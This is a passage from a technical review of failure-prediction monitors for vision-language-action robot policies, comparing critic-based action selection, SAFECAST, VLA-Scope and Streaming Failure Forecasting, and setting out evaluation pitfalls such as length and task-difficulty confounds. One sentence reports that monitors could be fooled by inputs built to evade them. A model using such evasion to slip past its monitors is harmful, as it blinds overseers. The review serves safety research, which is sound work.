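The filter is also far too slow for a real robot. It took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds when the proposed chunk was safe and usually 5 to 8 seconds when it wasn't, but the robot finishes the chunk's five actions in 0.25 seconds. The filter needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, and two of the benchmarks Bolla tried could not do this.

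### Ranking for task success

Nakamoto, Kwok and their colleagues could reply that they built their critics to improve task success, not to prevent a 5 mm bump. Bolla tested neither V-GPS nor RoboMonkey, and his critics learned from far less varied data. A weak ranking may also help task success more than safety, because a robot can retry a missed grasp, but a single violation makes the whole episode unsafe.

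There is also direct evidence that these critics' scores help. On the eggplant task, choosing randomly among Octo's samples succeeded 49% of the time, the same as Octo alone, while choosing with V-GPS succeeded 84% of the time. A critic that recognized only dangerous states would have done no better than random choice. However, the random-choice control covers only one simulated task, and RoboMonkey's same-state test measured closeness to a demonstration rather than success.

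More recent verifiers also did better than random choice. In *DIVER*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a policy's internal features, using rollouts labeled as successes or failures. It gives more weight to moments when the policy's sampled actions differ most, such as just before a grasp. On simulated kitchen tasks with π0.5, it raised success to 54.7%, compared with 44.1% for random choice. On a real arm, success rose from 58.3% with the policy alone to 71.9%. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also reports beating random choice from the same candidates, with an average success rate of 82.3% on four LIBERO-10 tasks. Bolla notes that he didn't test DIVER, so it isn't known whether such a verifier could also rank actions by safety.

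Critics can also rank candidate actions poorly when the goal is task success rather than safety. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested Cosmos Policy by returning a simulator to the same state, executing each of 16 candidates, and letting the policy finish the task. Over 48 states, random choice succeeded 68.9% of the time and choosing by the model's own value estimate succeeded 66.7% of the time, while a perfect choice would have succeeded 79.2% of the time. In a second set of 64 states, random choice reached 50.2% and the value estimate 51.6%, while a perfect choice would have reached 59.4%.

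In 42 of the first 48 states, all 16 candidates led to the same result, so no critic could have made a difference. In the other six, Cosmos Policy's value estimate had an average AUROC of 0.54, but six states are too few to measure reliably how well it ranks candidates. The estimate also wasn't trained on the outcomes of these rollouts, whereas DIVER's verifier learns from rollouts of the policy it will later guide.

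Selection may also help less as a policy improves. In the *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026), a Q-function chose among eight candidate actions as a robot screwed in a light bulb. For an early version of the policy, this cut the average number of attempts from 8.5 to 4.9. The report attributes the benefit mainly to the robot exploring more varied actions, and warns that this exploration might harm a policy that is already close to its best.

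## Monitors after conditions change: SAFECAST and Streaming Failure Forecasting

Engineers usually train a monitor and calibrate its threshold only once, but conditions keep changing afterward. Someone moves a lamp or bumps a camera, the gripper pads wear down, or the company updates the policy or gives it a new task. Because the monitor is also a learned model, these changes can make its scores unreliable just when the policy starts to fail more often.

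### A wrong threshold or a lost ranking

A change in conditions may shift all the scores up or down, so that the old threshold no longer gives the intended false-alarm rate. It may also reorder the scores, so that failures no longer score higher than successes. The invented scores below show the difference. Each is the highest score in one rollout, and the monitor raises an alarm above 0.4.

| Condition | Successes | Failures | Failures caught | False alarms | AUROC |
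|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Scores shifted up | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Scores scrambled | 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.70 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.56 |

Raising the threshold to 0.6 fully corrects for the shifted scores, but no threshold works for the scrambled ones. With the scrambled scores, the monitor catches only one of the three failures at 0.6, and any threshold low enough to catch all three also flags two successes. Recalibration moves the threshold without reordering the scores, so it can't restore a lost ranking.

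Both problems appear in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026). On a simulated benchmark, the researchers calibrated thresholds from the highest score in each successful rollout. These thresholds met the false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of experiments on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on new tasks. The misses on familiar tasks are unsurprising because conformal calibration only bounds the average false-alarm rate.

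The researchers measured ranking by plotting the share of failures caught before they happened against the false-alarm rate, up to a rate of 40%, and taking the area under the curve as a percentage of the maximum. Random alarms at the start of a rollout would score 20%. SAFE-LSTM's score fell from 75.5% on familiar LIBERO-10 tasks to 34.9% on new ones, and from 44.5% to 25.1% on a real robot. The area covers every threshold in that range, so recalibrating could not have recovered the loss.

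Podolinsky and colleagues propose a calibration method that uses failures as well as successes and returns no threshold if the data can't support the requested error rates. Among the experiments where it returned a threshold, 40% to 86% met the false-alarm target on new tasks. For most targets, however, it returned none in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments, so those percentages exclude the hardest cases for the method.

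### SAFECAST: preparing for changes in advance

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) starts from SAFE's probe, which predicts failure from a policy's activations, and adds rollouts from altered conditions to the probe's training or calibration data. Each added rollout comes from changing the scene or the wording of the instruction, running the policy again, and recording whether it succeeds. Training on these rollouts changes the probe's scores and can improve how well they rank rollouts by risk of failure, while using them for calibration changes only the threshold for predicting failure.

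In simulation, the alterations were three paraphrases of each instruction and extra objects that didn't affect the task. The test used 2,406 rollouts from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that also changes the camera, lighting, layout and the robot's starting position. On a real Franka arm, the test conditions included clutter, unfamiliar objects, new tasks and different lighting.

The table shows F1 scores averaged over a range of thresholds. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. "Always alarm" flags every rollout.

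| Policy and setting | Always alarm | SAFE | Altered calibration data | Altered training data | SAFECAST (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.737 | 0.752 | 0.753 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.863 | 0.869 | 0.873 |
| π0, real | 0.732 | 0.409 | 0.448 | 0.584 | 0.541 |
| π0-FAST, real | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.753 | 0.811 | 0.805 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings. Most of the improvement came from the training data, so the wrong threshold seems to have been the smaller problem. But with π0 on the real arm, no version of the monitor, at any threshold setting, matched the F1 score of flagging every rollout. Flagging every rollout scores well there because about 58% of them failed, but a useful monitor should still do better.

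The paper also reports AUROCs, including a rise from 0.263 to 0.381 for π0 on the real arm. The calculation covers only the false-alarm rates that the tested thresholds reached, so 0.5 isn't the chance level and these values don't show that the probe is worse than guessing. Lower thresholds can increase the area just by covering more false-alarm rates. Altering only the calibration data raised the AUROC in all four settings, even though the probe's scores stayed the same.

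Simulation can supply much of the training data. A probe trained in simulation, with altered real rollouts used only for calibration, had an F1 of 0.523 on the real arm, compared with 0.478 for one that used only real data. Adding more kinds of alteration, such as colored tabletops, dim light and instructions in the passive voice, generally made the monitor worse. The number of training updates stayed fixed, so the probe trained less on each rollout, which may partly explain the decline.

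*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) also prepares in advance, but its monitor identifies the kind of change. A classifier looks at the first image and instruction and picks one of seven categories, such as a moved camera or a new layout. A second model combines that category with the robot's actions and the policy's activations to predict failure. This second step is necessary because changed conditions don't always cause failure; OpenVLA succeeded in 751 of 1,400 rollouts under them. After 60 actions, the monitor's AUROC was 0.85. However, the system gives no failure score if it classifies the scene as familiar, and it misclassified 39% of the changed layouts this way.

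Both systems depend on engineers anticipating the right changes, and Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that SAFECAST may do worse on unanticipated changes. Deliberate tampering is even harder to handle. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) found that monitors able to catch crude tampering did no better than guessing on inputs designed to evade them.

### Streaming Failure Forecasting: learning from each outcome

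*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (SFF; Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the monitor during deployment, after every rollout. Sirius-RM also learns from deployment but retrains between rounds. SFF needs only one label per rollout, success or failure, and no signal that conditions have changed.

1. Before deployment, a small network learns to predict failure from the policy's activations and the elapsed time. In the simulated tests, it trains on 140 ordinary rollouts, and another 60 set the first threshold.
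2. The network's hidden layers then stay fixed. At each decision they output 128 features, which the system combines with the elapsed time and a constant into a vector z of 130 numbers.
3. The readout, a single list of weights θ, turns these numbers into a failure score, θ·z. The monitor raises an alarm if the highest score so far exceeds the threshold τ.
4. After the rollout, the system refits θ to the outcome. If the rollout succeeded, it also adjusts τ.

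Apart from a tiny penalty on large weights, the new readout after rollout e minimizes:

Σₖ ρ^(e − k) · (average of (yₖ − θ·z)² over rollout k) + a · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here yₖ is 1 if rollout k failed and 0 if it succeeded. Averaging within each rollout prevents long failures from outweighing short successes. The factor ρ slowly reduces the weight of old rollouts. At the chosen value of 0.999, a rollout has half its weight after about 700 more rollouts. The last term keeps θ close to the original readout θ₀ while there are few outcomes to learn from, and the value of a sets how strongly it does so.

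Suppose the original readout relies entirely on one hidden feature that used to be high before failures. After the task changes, that feature is 0.5 in every rollout, so every rollout gets the same score. If another feature is now 0.9 in failures and 0.1 in successes, refitting the readout to put weight on that feature ranks failures above successes again. Refitting can't help if no feature differs between successes and failures.

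Jadhav and colleagues first tried to keep training the whole network by temporal differences, the way a critic is trained. The network's hidden weights changed by only 0.2% to 2.8%, and it never ranked failures clearly better than a frozen monitor. SFF instead refits the readout, a problem that has an exact solution and takes little computation. It needs about 2 milliseconds per decision on one core of a small onboard computer, and it doesn't have to store past rollouts.

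### A threshold that moves only after successes

The threshold follows a version of adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. After each successful rollout, the system updates it as follows:

τ ← τ + η · (F − α)

F is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, α is the target false-alarm rate, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. Nine successes without an alarm therefore cancel one false alarm, so the threshold has no net change when one in ten successes triggers an alarm, which is the target rate.

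Unlike ordinary conformal calibration, this rule controls the false-alarm rate even if new rollouts don't resemble the calibration rollouts. After N successes, the false-alarm rate so far is within 21/N of the target, however the scores change. The bound is loose at first (21 percentage points after 100 successes). It also applies only to the average over the whole deployment, so the rate can be well above the target for a week even if the average is close to it. Like the ordinary guarantee, the bound doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses.

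The threshold must be updated only after successful rollouts, because an alarm during a failure is correct. Updating it after every rollout let correct alarms raise it too. The false-alarm rate dropped to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29% of failures by the end of the rollout, compared with 94% under the success-only rule.

### How the clock and the task can inflate results

A score that simply grows with time can look accurate because failed rollouts run to the time limit. On LIBERO-Spatial, Jadhav and colleagues found that an alarm based only on elapsed time would flag every failure at a false-alarm rate of 10%. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measured the same effect in another set of rollouts, where successes took a median of 13 decisions, failures took 28, and the number of decisions alone had an AUROC of 1.000.

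To remove this advantage, Jadhav and colleagues compare each rollout's highest score only up to the step at which the task's shortest success ends. Suppose three successes end after 60, 80 and 100 steps, a failure runs for 220, and the score is the step number divided by 220. Over full rollouts, the failure peaks at 1.00 and the successes at 0.27, 0.36 and 0.45, so the score separates them perfectly. Over the first 60 steps, all four peak at 0.27. On LIBERO-Spatial, this cutoff reduces the AUROC of elapsed time to exactly 0.500.

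The same cut can show whether other scores depend on recording length. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) applied it to methods for finding defective robot demonstrations. Two of them had an AUROC of 1.000 on full recordings but only 0.761 and 0.440 after the cut. However, the cut excludes any failure that begins after the point where the fastest success ended. Comparing rollouts after a fixed number of actions, as Zhu and colleagues do, also gives every rollout the same amount of time.

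Long failures can also distort frame-by-frame tests. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), about 65% of the frames in OpenVLA's simulated failures came after the failure had begun. The share was 9% to 14% on a real robot, where an operator stopped failing attempts early. A frame-by-frame test in simulation therefore mostly measures whether a monitor recognizes a failure that has already begun.

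Time-varying thresholds, which FAIL-Detect and SAFE use, have a related weakness when failed rollouts outlast the successes used for calibration. On a long simulated benchmark, *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) found that the longest success in a calibration set of 50 lasted 38 or 39 action chunks on average, while failures ran for 52. The successes provide no normal scores for the last part of a failed rollout, so implementations repeat each success's final score. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold instead, because a changed scene can also alter the robot's speed.

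Differences in task difficulty can inflate a monitor's AUROC even when every rollout has the same length. Suppose a robot attempts a hard task ten times and fails nine, then attempts an easy one ten times and fails once. A monitor that outputs 0.9 throughout the hard task and 0.1 throughout the easy one has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 rollouts. Within either task, every rollout has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. An operator could use the scores to identify the hard task, but not to see which attempt is going wrong. Bolla's critics had the same problem, since they could identify dangerous states but not which actions in those states were dangerous.

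*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) found this effect in software agents. One predictor had an AUROC of 0.77 over all tasks but below 0.58 within tasks, because 99.9% of the pairs used for the overall figure were attempts at different tasks. Jadhav and colleagues therefore compare each failure only with successes at the same task under the same conditions.

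### SFF under simulated changes

The simulated tests used SmolVLA, a small VLA. Every 60 rollouts, the conditions changed without notice to dimmer light, recolored objects, a moved camera, worn fingers, or weaker movements. Jadhav and colleagues designed SFF on one set of tasks, fixed its settings, and ran each of five test suites once. The table shows within-task AUROC starting at the 21st rollout after each change. The frozen monitor is the same network with its original readout, and the novelty score measures distance from familiar successes.

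| Test suite | Frozen | SFF | SAFE-MLP | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 0.707 | 0.736 | 0.739 | 0.663 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.748 | 0.729 | 0.805 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.796 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, new random seeds | 0.719 | 0.752 | 0.728 | 0.756 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, different policy | 0.663 | 0.656 | 0.603 | 0.629 |

SFF ranked failures better than the frozen monitor on four suites, but only by 0.02 to 0.05, and on LIBERO-10 the 95% interval for the difference just reaches zero. On the last suite, which used a version of SmolVLA that the researchers fine-tuned themselves, updating made no clear difference. Pooling scores across tasks would have made SFF look better there too. A simpler version of SFF, without the pull toward the original readout, did slightly better than SFF on the four suites where SFF helped.

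A monitor that started over, retraining on recent rollouts whenever a statistical test detected a change, ranked below the frozen monitor on every suite. On the design suite, the test detected changes a median of 17 rollouts late.

SFF's overall false-alarm rate stayed between 8.2% and 8.9%, close to the 10% target, while the rate with SAFE's fixed threshold ranged from 8.2% to 23.2%. But when the lighting and the objects changed together, SFF's rate rose to between 19% and 37%. The policy failed much more often in this case, which left few successes for correcting the threshold. On one suite, 77% of these rollouts failed, leaving about 14 successes in a block of 60. Raising the threshold by 0.27 would take at least six false alarms, which is more than 40% of those successes.

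### SFF on recordings of real robots

The real-robot test used 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on small, low-cost SO-101 arms. For each pair of tasks, the monitor trained on 10 runs of one task and used 5 more to set its threshold. It scored the remaining runs of that task, and then the test switched to the other task without warning. Most switches also changed the policy's weights, because each task had its own fine-tuned policy. A few changed only the policy's version. The reset monitor in the table was given the exact time of the switch and retrained on runs of the new task.

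| Policy | Frozen, before the switch | Frozen, after | Reset at the switch | SFF, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.565 | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 0.723 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| π0 | 0.582 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 0.608 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.656 |

After the switch, the frozen monitor's within-task AUROC was close to chance, and SFF did better with every policy. For π0, the frozen monitor was no worse after the switch than before, so SFF improved on a monitor that was already weak. For π0.5, SFF recovered less than half of the loss. SFF's average AUROC of 0.656 means that it still ranks the failure below the success in about a third of failure-success pairs from the same task.

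SFF and the frozen monitor both scored 0.53 over the first ten runs after a switch, so an operator would have little protection just after a change. In runs 21 to 30, SFF scored 0.71 and the frozen monitor scored 0.51. A company usually knows when it changes a robot's task, so the reset monitor is the fairer comparison. SFF's average lead over it was only 0.044.

Updating also hurts performance when conditions don't change. Before the switch, SFF averaged 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen monitor and 0.68 for SAFE-MLP. The average gain over the frozen monitor fell from 0.121 to 0.043 when a, the strength of the pull toward the original readout, was 100 instead of 10.

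All of these results come from replaying recordings, and SFF hasn't yet run live on a robot. Five calibration runs are also too few to set a 10% threshold, so the real-robot test measures only ranking, not false alarms.

### When outcomes are wrong, late or missing

SFF assumes that somebody correctly labels every rollout. To test this, Jadhav and colleagues reversed a fifth of the outcomes that the readout learned from. On two of the four simulated suites where SFF had helped, it then did worse than the frozen monitor in the same runs. On the real recordings, within-task AUROC fell by 0.036. Removing half of the outcomes made little difference in simulation but lowered AUROC by 0.060 on the real recordings, where there were far fewer outcomes to learn from. Delivering outcomes five rollouts late lowered it by 0.021.

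These tests still used the correct labels to adjust the threshold. In deployment, a failure mislabeled as a success would affect the threshold too. If the monitor had correctly raised an alarm for that failure, the rule would count the alarm as false and raise the threshold, making the monitor more likely to miss the next failure.

When an alarm stops the robot, the monitor can't learn whether the rollout would have succeeded, as with ContactGuard's aborted grasps. Jadhav and colleagues simulated this by stopping half of the flagged rollouts and hiding their outcomes from the readout, which changed its ranking by at most 0.019. But if every alarm stopped the robot, no flagged rollout could count as a success, so the threshold would never rise. Each success without an alarm would lower it by 0.005, making false alarms steadily more common. Letting some flagged rollouts continue would prevent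 this, but some of them would fail.
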